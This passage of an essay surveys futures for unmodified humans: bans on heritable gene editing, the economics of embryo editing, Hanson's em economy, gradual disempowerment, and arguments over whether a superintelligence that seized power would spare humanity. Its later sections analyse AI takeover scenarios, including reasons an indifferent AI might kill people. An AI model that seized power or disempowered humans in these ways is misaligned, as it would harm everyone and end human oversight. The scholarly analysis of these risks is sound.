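The health lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi took Silver's forecast seriously enough to propose an international ban. Their article *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002) drafts a "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species". Countries that joined would have to prohibit starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, sperm or egg whose inheritable genes had been deliberately changed. Starting either kind of pregnancy would become an international crime. Member countries would also have to regulate fertility clinics, and could not exempt themselves from any part of the treaty.

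The argument that concerns baseline humans most directly is about genocide, and it has four steps:

1. Cloning leads to attempts to make "better" children.
2. If the attempts succeed, a new species or subspecies emerges.
3. The new species probably regards ordinary humans as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter. (Whether it would in fact have a higher moral status is a separate question.)
4. Ordinary humans see the threat and may strike first.

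On this view, a genetic engineer who answers to nobody is a potential bioterrorist. The lawyers also argue that nobody has the right to alter the species without a decision by a body that represents everyone on Earth. They think supporters of the technology should have to prove that it is more likely to help than to harm.

The lawyers agree with Silver about where a free market would lead, but deny that it is unstoppable. Governments around the world had already condemned human cloning, and the lawyers saw this as a chance for broader cooperation on biotechnology.

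Gregory Stock, an advocate of enhancement, objected that such a treaty would be unenforceable. As Annas and colleagues summarise his argument, every nation would have an economic incentive to defect and capture the market. A determined couple might need only one permissive country. But a ban could prevent a GenRich class without stopping every enhanced birth, because a few hundred enhanced children born abroad would be far fewer than 10 per cent of Americans.

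Kornienko disputes the steps about a new species and about violence. Besides her biological arguments, she points out that professional athletes and academic mathematicians have extraordinary abilities and many chances to meet, but haven't formed supremacist movements. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because mathematicians don't control the economy or pass their positions on to their children. She also concedes that people might treat the enhanced as a separate species even if biologists did not, as racists have done with groups that barely differ genetically. That belief alone could lead either group to persecute the other.

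The draft also bans much more than the genocide argument can justify. Correcting a disease gene to the version most people already have would not create a new species, but it would be a crime under the treaty. For such cases, the lawyers argue separately that the danger of the experiments to the children is enough to justify a ban. That argument would no longer apply if the technique became safe.

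No treaty of this kind followed. The nearest equivalent, listed in Annas's *The Bioethics of Germline Gene Editing* (2019), is the Declaration on Human Cloning, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration calls for bans on cloning and some genetic engineering, but it is not binding.

### What embryo selection and editing can do

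Parents can already choose among embryos, which is much less powerful than editing their genes. For decades, clinics have tested embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) for single-gene diseases and abnormal chromosomes. Since 2019, companies have also offered polygenic screening, which adds up the small effects of many gene variants to estimate an embryo's risk of conditions such as heart disease, diabetes and schizophrenia.

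How much polygenic embryo screening helps depends on how parents use the scores. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (2021) modelled the options and found minimal benefit if parents reject only embryos with very high scores. Choosing the lowest-scoring embryo can lower the relative risk substantially if there are enough viable embryos. For a disease that affects one person in a hundred, however, halving the risk spares only one child in two hundred. *PEStimate* (2026) reports that professional societies object that the scores predict poorly and that couples have few embryos to choose from.

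Embryo selection is even weaker for the traits that would matter to a GenRich family. According to the 2024 review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, the expected gains in height or intelligence are small and uncertain. Companies sell embryo screening for such purposes anyway. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* describes a $5,999 service from Nucleus Genomics that promised to optimise intelligence, longevity and left-handedness.

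Editing many genes at once could have much larger effects. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, cite earlier calculations that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation through selection. They modelled what would happen if scientists could instead change the ten most useful known variants for each of five diseases:

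| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | Predicted risk after ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | Under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

In a model by Visscher and colleagues, five edits would lower "bad" (LDL) cholesterol by about five standard deviations, because there are rare variants with strong protective effects. Ten edits would lower blood pressure or fasting glucose by about one standard deviation. The model does not cover mental abilities, although the researchers think it conceivable that editing could one day produce large changes in intelligence. They estimate that editing tens or hundreds of variants might become technically possible in about 30 years.

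The model assumes that the listed variants cause the diseases, although most are only statistically associated with them. If the two most important variants for coronary disease turned out not to cause it, the predicted reduction in risk would drop from 32-fold to less than 10-fold. Variants that protect against one disease can also raise the risk of another, and edits can alter the wrong part of the genome. Carmi, Greely and Mitchell argue in *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025) that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain. The figures are best read as an upper limit, and they do not show that anyone could create Silver's GenRich scientist.

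Even so, the modelling shows how enhancement could leave unmodified people worse off without harming any of them directly. Visscher and colleagues found that inequality in disease risk rises as the first people have their genomes edited, and starts to fall only after more than half the population has done so. Those who remain unedited can then account for most of the illness. On the diabetes figures above, they would have about 85 per cent of all cases if nine people in ten had edited genomes. Society might lose interest in treating a disease that most people no longer feared, though in Cyprus, screening made the blood disorder beta-thalassaemia rarer and left more resources for each remaining patient.

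Editing even one gene in an embryo is still unreliable. An editing tool may change some cells and miss others, and doctors can safely remove only a few cells to check the result. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) says better tools have not solved this problem. In 2026, Dieter Egli and colleagues released a preprint on base editing, which alters single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. Journalists praised its "startling precision", but The Hastings Center's *Off Target* warned that such coverage could make the technology look safer and more inevitable than the evidence supports.

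### Companies and laws in 2025 and 2026

Several American startups set out in 2025 to edit embryos for pregnancy. Bootstrap Bio stopped work late that year, and Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026. A report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes the closures to money and internal conflict. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics, which says it will correct severe inherited diseases and operate only in the United States. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* that in September 2026 the company was testing its method on cells in New York. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has invested in a third company, Preventive, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Silicon Valley's race to produce genetically engineered humans*.

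These companies mostly speak of preventing disease, but very few couples need embryo editing for that. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve parents certain to pass the disorder to every embryo. Nearly all other couples could select a healthy embryo. Max Berry, a co-founder of Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that this left enhancement as the only real purpose, and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. IVF accounted for only 2.6 per cent of American births in 2023, so far more people would have to conceive in clinics for a tenth of the population to be GenRich.

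In the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration to test a new technology on people, and Congress has barred the agency from accepting any application that involves edited embryos. Privately funded laboratory research remains legal, according to a Bloomberg report on Jewish World Review. Preventive has looked for places with looser rules, including the United Arab Emirates, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*. Silver predicted this, and he was also right that the procedure itself might be cheap, since Preventive's co-founder Lucas Harrington has put it at as little as a few thousand dollars. Silver paid less attention to the cost of showing that it works and is safe, which a small clinic could not easily afford.

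In 2018, despite the bans, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, and he went to prison for the experiment. No other case of babies born from edited embryos is publicly known.

More than 50 countries had prohibited heritable editing by 2020, according to the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020). The Oviedo Convention, a binding European treaty on medicine and human rights, also prohibits it in 29 of them. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reports that the Japanese parliament passed a law in July 2026 to prevent the birth of children with edited genomes. South Africa's ethics council withdrew its guidelines on heritable editing in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates raised concerns. A public consultation on whether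 to allow heritable editing at all began in October 2026, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

In 2025, three cell and gene therapy organisations asked for a ten-year global ban on heritable gene editing, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. In October 2026, the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for enforceable international standards, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). Their proposal would regulate the technology as it moves towards clinical use, whereas Annas and colleagues wanted to outlaw every pregnancy involving it.

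## Humans living off property in an economy of machine minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a world where baseline humans have no work and live on the shares, bonds and houses they own. They depend on machines to respect their ownership. Silver's Naturals, by contrast, still work in the economy after losing control of it, and Moravec's humans would draw pensions from taxes on robot firms.

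### Hanson's economy of brain emulations

Hanson assumes that engineers learn to make brain emulations, which he calls "ems", before anyone builds human-level artificial intelligence another way. A firm can then train one em for a job and copy it a million times. Factories make workers as fast as they make computers, and competition among the copies pushes almost all wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. A typical em thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human, and most ems are copies of the few hundred most productive people.

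In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that all humans would have to retire, but that as a group they would be rich and quickly get richer. They would have owned everything the em economy grew out of, so they could keep real estate, stocks, bonds and patents in it. The ems would crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of Earth to humans, "at least for a while".

Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks. Today's world economy doubles about every 15 years, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. Hanson expects the em era to last roughly two years, and doubling once a month for that long would multiply output about 17 million times. Humans would barely have time to change their habits. He doesn't claim to know what would follow the em era, so his forecast covers only the first year or two of their retirement.

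Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan criticized the growth forecast in an exchange on Econlib (2016). He argued that zoning laws or shortages of key materials could slow growth, and that an economy that doubles every month has to overcome such obstacles ever faster. Hanson answered that farming and industry had each brought huge jumps in growth despite obstacles.

Hanson also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, but by late 2026 such systems did a good deal of expert work and nobody had emulated a human brain. Most of his economic analysis depends only on factories being able to copy workers cheaply, so it also applies to other machine minds. His hopes for how the machines would treat humans depend more on the machines being copies of people.

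### Why the machines might respect human property

Hanson compares the humans to today's pensioners. In his abstract of the chapter on humans, he writes that people don't kill retirees and take their savings partly because doing so would endanger the legal, financial and political order that everyone relies on. Many people also have personal ties to retirees. He concedes that workers today expect to retire one day, whereas no em expects to become human. But old ems would retire too and be vulnerable in similar ways.

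On this account, humans need the machines to obey the law but not to be kind. Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* that people choosing a country to retire to should care more about whether its citizens obey the law than about their values. If machines keep the peace with humans using the same law they use among themselves, even a small income should buy humans "a comfortable if not central place".

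Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* compares human property to property in Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the law and take it, but every owner would then wonder who was next, and people would work and invest less. A coalition of machines that robbed humans would create the same fear among machines.

This deterrent is weakest when everyone can see who the victims will be. Governments have often seized the property of one unpopular group while everyone else's stayed secure. A rule that allowed taking property only from biological humans might not frighten any machines. It would worry them more if some of them resembled the victims, as Hanson's retired ems would, and less if they weren't copied from people and never retired.

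Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want machines to have property rights, but for a different reason. They argue that under present law, humans and AI systems will probably end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disempower or destroy the other whatever the other does, even though the conflict would be very destructive. Letting AI systems own property and make contracts, as corporations do, would give them something to lose.

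Humans might also lose property legally, through taxes. Hanson points out in *Em Redistribution* that a typical em would be poorer than the poorest human, so an ordinary welfare system that covered both groups would move money from humans to ems. If the system accounted for the higher cost of supporting humans, it might also encourage or require humans who needed help to become ems.

Caplan's sharpest objection is that even a small risk of expropriation in each em generation adds up quickly in human time. He calculated that if each generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humans, the chance would reach about 40 per cent in one human year. That figure assumes about 100 em generations a year. At Hanson's typical speed, a human year contains 1,000 em years, or 40 generations of 25 years, and the risk is about 18 per cent. Either annual risk would compound to an alarming level over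 a decade. The calculation treats the risk in each generation as independent, though a custom might become safer after lasting for many generations. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees.

### A growing fortune and a shrinking share

Humans could keep every title they hold and still become economically insignificant. Suppose humans and machines each own half of all wealth. Machine wealth grows at 10 per cent a year, and human wealth at 9 per cent because humans consume more of their returns. With continuous compounding, the human share after *t* years is:

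share = 1 / (1 + e<sup>0.01*t*</sup>)

The 0.01 is the gap between the two growth rates.

| Years | Human share of all wealth | Human wealth, compared with the start | Machine wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 27% | 8,100 times | 22,000 times |
| 500 | 0.7% | 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> times | 5.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> times |

(Compounding once a year gives human shares of about 29 per cent and 1 per cent, and human wealth grows 5,500-fold in the first century.) No physical economy could grow as much as the last row implies, but the human share depends only on the gap between the growth rates. The share would fall much faster in Hanson's economy. If machine wealth doubled every month and human wealth grew a tenth more slowly, the human share would fall from a half to 0.7 per cent in six years.

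The humans in this example become poor only by comparison. Their share keeps falling because their spending rises in step with their wealth. If they instead fixed their spending permanently at its first-year level, 1 per cent of their original fortune, and reinvested the rest at 10 per cent, their share would settle at about 47 per cent. They would have to live on a fixed budget while their wealth grew thousands of times over, and their numbers could grow only if each person spent less.

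Thrift wouldn't be enough if machines also earned higher returns. Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares humans to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players, often without violence. Most of the new wealth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to newcomers who started small and reinvested their profits.

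Aristocrats could have sold land and bought into industry, but Millidge doubts that investors can ever own a share of everything, because the fastest growth tends to happen in new firms that outsiders can't easily buy or assess. He also shows that if the original owners lose 1 per cent of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, they hold about 37 per cent after 100 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents in real economies probably capture less than half of new value. If their share halved in every round, it would fall below 1 per cent after seven.

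Ownership may also give humans less control than it appears to. Caplan thought humans would be "ultimately in charge" of the em economy, and asked whether anyone should pity General Motors' majority shareholders for not assembling the cars themselves. Millidge replies, in effect, that shareholders already struggle to supervise managers who know the business better. Humans would have to supervise managers who were also smarter and faster than them, so they might lose practical control long before they lost their shares.

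### What a large fortune may not buy

Machines can increase the supply of cars and medicines, but not the area of Earth's surface. If the total rent for land stays a constant fraction of all wealth, the amount of land humans can rent depends on their share of wealth, however large their fortune is. In the example above, a family that starts with one hectare and always spends the same fraction of its wealth on rent can afford about 5,400 square metres after 100 years and about 130 after 500. It can still buy almost unlimited amounts of anything machines can mass-produce.

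Renters would be in danger first. A family that owned its hectare would be much safer, provided it never had to sell and the government didn't tax the land on its market value. Energy and raw materials could become unaffordable in the same way as land, and humans can't do without them.

How soon this would happen depends on how much the machines want the land. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) estimate that around 5 per cent of world income goes to natural resources, with few signs of a rise. A typical American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They expect the resource share to stay low for a long time, then approach 100 per cent as solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Humans who had kept their land until then would own the scarcest asset in the economy.

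### The objection in *Gradual Disempowerment*

Hanson's case assumes that law, markets and government will go on protecting people who contribute nothing to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) disputes this, arguing that large institutions have served people fairly well partly because they needed human labour and thought to function. Voting and consumer choice also help, but most people underestimate how much this need matters because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

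In the United States, wages make up about 60 per cent of national income and consumer spending about 70 per cent of GDP, so firms mostly hire people in order to sell to people. Once machines do the work better, any firm that insists on human staff or close human supervision falls behind. As wages disappear, humans account for a smaller share of spending, and producers give less attention to what humans want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative disempowerment", in which humans are prosperous but have little influence, from "absolute disempowerment", in which they struggle to get necessities. Machines might outbid humans for land and energy, or markets might stop maintaining the supply chains that only humans need.

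Ideas have so far needed human minds to spread. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a culture could become. If machines also create, select and pass on ideas, a culture can keep spreading after it stops benefiting humans. In the milder outcome, human art flourishes at the margins, as the researchers say many Indigenous cultures in North America do today. In the worse outcome, machine-made propaganda and entertainment exploit human weaknesses faster than people can learn to resist.

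Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. That need has encouraged rulers to educate people and extend political rights. The researchers point to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue or similar income and can listen less to their citizens. A government that taxed machine firms and policed the country with machines would need its citizens even less. It might still hold elections, but it could prevent a revolt.

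These changes could reinforce one another. If humans lost their wages, the obvious remedy would be state support. But that would give the state economic power over its citizens just as it stopped depending on them. This could happen without any machine plotting against people, because firms and governments have their own reasons to replace them.

Trammell and Patel answer the political part of the argument. They write that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and that AI may spread destructive abilities widely. They hope a society could design a safe version, in which citizens have enough power to demand a say without being able to wreck everything. They compare this to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit. But the task is harder than the comparison suggests, because people can exercise on their own, while citizens would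 need institutions to give them this power, which Trammell and Patel don't describe. A government with machine police could also confiscate dangerous tools.

Rentier states also vary more than the objection suggests. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But it still taxes wages and needs its workers, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need its citizens at all. Millidge expects human political power to outlast human economic power, and thinks governments may well keep distributing a large surplus to people without work.

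The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* also seems to require that people tolerate the process for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption while humans steadily lose power. Mass unemployment might provoke strikes, bans or a change of government well before machines could suppress them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken this resistance, since a country that held back would fall behind its rivals. A backlash would therefore have to spread across the leading economies to stop the process, though a backlash in one country might still win better terms for its people.

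The researchers suggest limiting the assets AI systems may own, taxing AI revenue and giving people AI delegates to represent them. They call limits on AI influence mostly stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the whole process. Limiting AI ownership conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems property rights. Those rights might give machines a reason to leave human property alone, but would also let them build fortunes that eventually dwarf it. Millidge favors restriction and wants to prevent independent AI populations that can copy and support themselves. He would prefer to keep humans in charge, while Salib and Goldstein's proposal is better suited to a world in which humans may have lost control.

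### Who would own the capital after full automation

Hanson claims that humans would be rich as a group, but the wealth might not be divided evenly among them. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, according to Trammell and Patel, and 42 per cent own no stocks. In an economy without wages, such people would have no income unless somebody gave them one. Hanson advises everyone to get assets or insurance well in advance, since the change could come within five years of its first clear signs.

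In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel started a wide debate by reviving the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth keeps concentrating because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because extra machines were of little use without workers to run them, so accumulating capital raised wages and lowered returns. Robots that could do every job would end this effect, and nearly all income would go to whoever owned the robots.

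The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If capital earned all income, the coefficient for income might reach 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality would then keep growing, because the most patient savers would build up wealth faster than everyone else and large investors could buy into private firms that were closed to small investors.

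Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a high share for capital is much easier to reach than a share of 100 per cent. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when the relative price changes. In a standard model with capital K and labour L:

capital income / labour income is proportional to (K/L)<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>

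Suppose capital earns 40 per cent of income today and capital per worker grows a hundredfold. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 0.5, which is within the range most studies support, capital's share falls below 1 per cent. If σ is 2, capital's share rises to 87 per cent and workers' share drops from 60 to 13 per cent, but output grows so much that wages still rise more than fourfold.

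Albrecht writes that labour's share can vanish only if machines are perfect substitutes for people or capital grows forever. Capital can grow forever only if its returns, after the cost of replacing worn-out and obsolete equipment, stay above what savers demand. Scarce land or fast progress could push returns below that level, the latter because each new generation of AI makes the previous one obsolete. He thinks capital's share might stop rising at 60 or 70 per cent.

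Albrecht's argument is strongest for the transition and weaker for a world like Hanson's, because he assumes a fixed number of workers, and ems are workers that a factory can copy. If a machine can do a person's job for a dollar a day, the person can't charge much more for it, even if human labour still has some value. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete, so a period of good wages wouldn't prove the danger had passed.

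Some people might still earn a living from work that customers want a human to do. In *What remains scarce after AGI*, Imas and Trammell (2026) treat this "relational sector" as the possibility to study if full employment continues. Trammell and Patel argue that, for their purposes, automation counts as full even if some jobs remain, as long as customers accept the machine-made alternative as a reasonable substitute and don't shift their spending to the human version as machine goods become plentiful.

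The pair propose a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide. This faces the same problem as Moravec's pension, because factories that need no workers can move wherever taxes are lowest. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, an investor with equal holdings in two countries who puts all new money into the low-tax one needs most of a decade to have twice as much there as in the other. At a return of 100 per cent, it takes less than a year. A tax haven might even outgrow the rest of the world and become too powerful to punish.

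Albrecht warns that such a tax would hurt workers while they are still needed, because investors would build fewer machines until returns recovered, leaving each worker with less equipment and lower pay. That objection no longer applies once nobody lives on wages. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right about states, voters would by then have much less power to demand the tax. This is an argument for passing the law early and letting the rate rise as wages shrink.

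In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the debate's assumptions, including that the world will go on supporting humans at all. Trammell and Patel mostly ask which humans will own the machines. Their conclusion that wealth flows to the most patient savers would also apply to machines that owned themselves, and such machines could be more patient than any family. Taxing them would also raise the question of how large a share humans should have.

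Even a fair initial division of property might not last. Without wages, a family that spent its capital could never earn it back, and its descendants would have to do without it too. Trammell and Patel suggest that the law might have to limit how fast people spend, to stop the poorest from running down the assets they and their heirs would live on.

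## Humans spared or kept by a superintelligence

Hanson's retired humans would rely on a legal system that machines needed to deal with one another. A single machine that took all power would have no equals to deal with, and humans would keep their property and lives only as long as it allowed. Such a machine would probably be a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds human performance in almost every field. In 1970, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said of computers in control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The philosopher Robert Sparrow opens *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) with the remark. Writers since Minsky disagree about whether a superintelligence would keep any humans and what it would do with those it kept.

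### Four of Tegmark's scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation Tegmark co-founded to reduce large-scale risks from technology. These four bear most directly on a residual population:

| Scenario | What the AI wants | What humans may decide |
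|---|---|---|
| Zookeeper | To keep some humans around | Nothing important; they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate |
| Protector god | The greatest possible human happiness, including a feeling of control | Apparently everything, though the AI steers events in secret and many people doubt that it exists |
| Benevolent dictator | A society that runs well under strict rules | How to live within rules they did not make; most people approve of them |
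| Libertarian utopia | No single aim, since several superintelligences live beside humans, cyborgs and brain emulations | What to do with their own property |

The zookeeper and the benevolent dictator differ in how they treat people and how people feel about it, but in both cases the AI makes every decision that matters. The protector god leaves ordinary decisions to humans but can quietly undo any of them. People could not try to renegotiate their position because they would not know they had one. Only the libertarian utopia gives humans a formal right, to property, and that right depends on very powerful owners continuing to respect the titles of very weak ones. Hanson's economy has the same problem.

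Humans also survive under Tegmark's "gatekeeper", a superintelligence that prevents anyone from building another and otherwise interferes as little as possible. They would run most of their own affairs, but technological progress would stop permanently. In the "descendants" scenario, machines replace humans but give them a graceful exit, and people are proud of the machines as parents are of their children. Moravec hoped for something similar. In "conquerors", the AI gets rid of humans because it considers them a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources.

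The institute asked readers which of the twelve futures they would prefer, and 14,866 people had responded when Tegmark (2017) reported the results in *Superintelligence survey*. It also asked whether superintelligence should exist at all, who should control it, and whether life should spread into space. The respondents chose to take a survey that accompanied a book about AI, so their preferences are poor evidence of what the public wants, even though a random sample of that size would have a margin of error below one percentage point. The institute's short descriptions of the futures are also leading, because they include how the inhabitants feel. For example, they say that most people like the dictator's rules and that the zookeeper's humans lament their fate.

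Conn's summary doesn't include a motive for the zookeeper. A machine that could do anything it liked with Earth would need a reason to keep people on it, unless it gave up nothing by keeping them.

### What it would cost to spare Earth's sunlight

Optimists about superintelligence often argue that the solar system is so large that a machine would have no use for Earth. The machine would indeed give up very little by leaving Earth alone. If it built a Dyson sphere, a structure of solar collectors surrounding the Sun to capture all of its light, it would have to leave a gap for the light that now falls on Earth.

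Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius *R* with an area of π*R*². By the time sunlight has travelled the distance *d* to Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The share that Earth receives is therefore:

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R*/2*d*)²

Earth's radius *R* is about 6.37 × 10<sup>6</sup> metres, and its distance *d* from the Sun is about 1.50 × 10<sup>11</sup> metres. The fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth is (*R*/2*d*)<sup>2</sup>, or about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. A superintelligence that left Earth its sunlight would give up less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output.

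The gap would have to follow Earth around its orbit. If the collectors stood still at Earth's distance and left open the whole strip along its orbit, the share of sunlight they missed would rise to *R*/*d*, or about one part in 23,500. Keeping only the people would take much less power. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use some 800 billion watts, or about 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> of the Sun's output. Growing their food would take more, because crops turn little of the light that falls on them into food.

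A superintelligence might take the Sun apart and use its mass to build computers. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. Without sunlight, the superintelligence would have to light Earth artificially. Nuclear fusion turns about 0.7 per cent of hydrogen's mass into energy, so full daylight would consume roughly 280 kilograms of hydrogen a second, or about four trillionths of the Sun's mass over a billion years. Although this is very little fuel, the superintelligence would have to maintain the lighting continuously for humanity's sake, whereas if it built a shell around an intact Sun, it would only have to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight.

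### Why a tiny cost is no reason to pay it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, replied to the optimists in 2024 by comparing Earth's share of sunlight to $77 of the roughly $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault could easily send $77 to a stranger, but his wealth gives him no reason to. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would likewise leave Earth its sunlight only if it wanted something that depended on that light.

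Yudkowsky meant the comparison only to defeat the argument from the size of the solar system, and it does. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would have no reason to spare Earth. Arnault has given about a thousandth of his fortune to charity, so very rich people do spend small amounts on others. A particular stranger has little chance of being chosen because there are so many possible causes, but humans would be less anonymous to a machine that they had built and trained on their own writing.

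Comparative advantage does not guarantee that humans could buy their sunlight from a superintelligence. Optimists sometimes appeal to this economic rule, which says that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, an efficient country and an inefficient one each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the first needs 26 hours of work and the second 50. If the first makes all the buns and the second makes most of the hot dogs, they need 25 hours and 45. This arithmetic assumes that both countries go on existing, and it leaves out what the efficient country could gain by taking the other's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work often earned less than the cost of their hay, and the horse population collapsed.

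Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and co-author, applies the same point to people in *But why would the AI kill us?* He argues that a capable enough AI would stop trading with humans once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. Gregory Stock, who opposed a treaty against genetic enhancement, disagrees in Live Science's *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* He thinks an AI would have no need to get rid of humans because they are so useful. That is plausible while machines need people to build their factories and keep their power stations running, but humans' usefulness will no longer protect them once robots can do those jobs.

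Soares adds reasons for an indifferent machine to kill people. Living things contain energy, and the machine can collect that energy as well as the Sun's. It gains from harvesting the biosphere whenever it gets more energy out than it puts in. If it leaves the biosphere alone but encloses the Sun, everything on Earth freezes. Humans who have built one superintelligence might build a second, which could become a serious rival, and he thinks it would be easier to kill them than to watch them forever.

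The first of these reasons is correct but weak. If all the living matter on Earth has a dry mass of about 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms, burning it would release roughly as much energy as the Sun gives off in 50 microseconds. The danger from rivals also seems to take few resources to prevent. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, answered Soares that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with the human body itself. So the indifferent machine has reasons to kill people, but almost any concern for them might outweigh those reasons. Soares accepts that an AI which enjoyed having humans around would not kill them. He thinks giving an AI even a slight concern of the right kind is nearly as hard as making it share human values in full.

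### Slight concern, or a buyer

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, made the best-known case for survival in a comment under Soares's essay. Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity. The largest cost of sparing people would be delay. An AI that industrialised as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and keeping Earth livable might slow it down by about a month. (Delay matters because distant galaxies slip permanently out of reach as the universe expands.)

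If sparing humans takes so small a share of an AI's resources, even a slight preference for doing so is enough. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that human societies readily spend more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in. He expects the preferences of AI systems to be messy too, and sees many ways an AI might come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, and thought Soares's view implied 99 per cent.

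There is a gap in this reasoning between caring slightly and giving up a slight share. Suppose that the AI can reach a billion galaxies and that sparing Earth costs it one of them. If the value it gets rises in proportion to the number of galaxies, it loses everything it could have done with a hundred billion stars, and a slight concern for humans may not make up for that. But if each further galaxy is worth less to it than the last, the loss can be negligible. For an AI whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the number of galaxies, *N*, losing one costs:

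ln *N* − ln(*N* − 1) ≈ 1/*N*

If an AI's utility grows with the logarithm of its resources, giving up one of its billion galaxies would reduce its utility by about one billionth of what it would gain by multiplying its resources by about 2.7. Christiano's argument therefore needs either an AI with diminishing returns of this kind or one whose concern for humans grows along with its other ambitions.

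An AI that cared nothing for humans might still keep them if others would give it something in return. Aliens it met later might want living humans or recordings of their brains. Another possibility is acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. For example, humans elsewhere who had built an obedient AI might set aside some resources for the goals of AIs that spared their own humans. Soares said that the version of this idea Christiano relied on had always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him. He accepted that aliens might buy stored minds or keep people in a zoo, but thought this mattered little compared with losing the rest of the universe.

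In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates a chance of about 85 per cent that an AI which had seized power would have some small motive to keep humans alive, through its own preferences or through trade. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough, so the overall chance that such a motive exists and is sufficient is about 70 per cent. It might fail because the AI was impatient, because rival AIs were in an industrial race, or because the AI never acted on such a minor priority. He also gives a 30 per cent chance of a much stronger motive, to which the AI would devote more than a thousandth of its resources.

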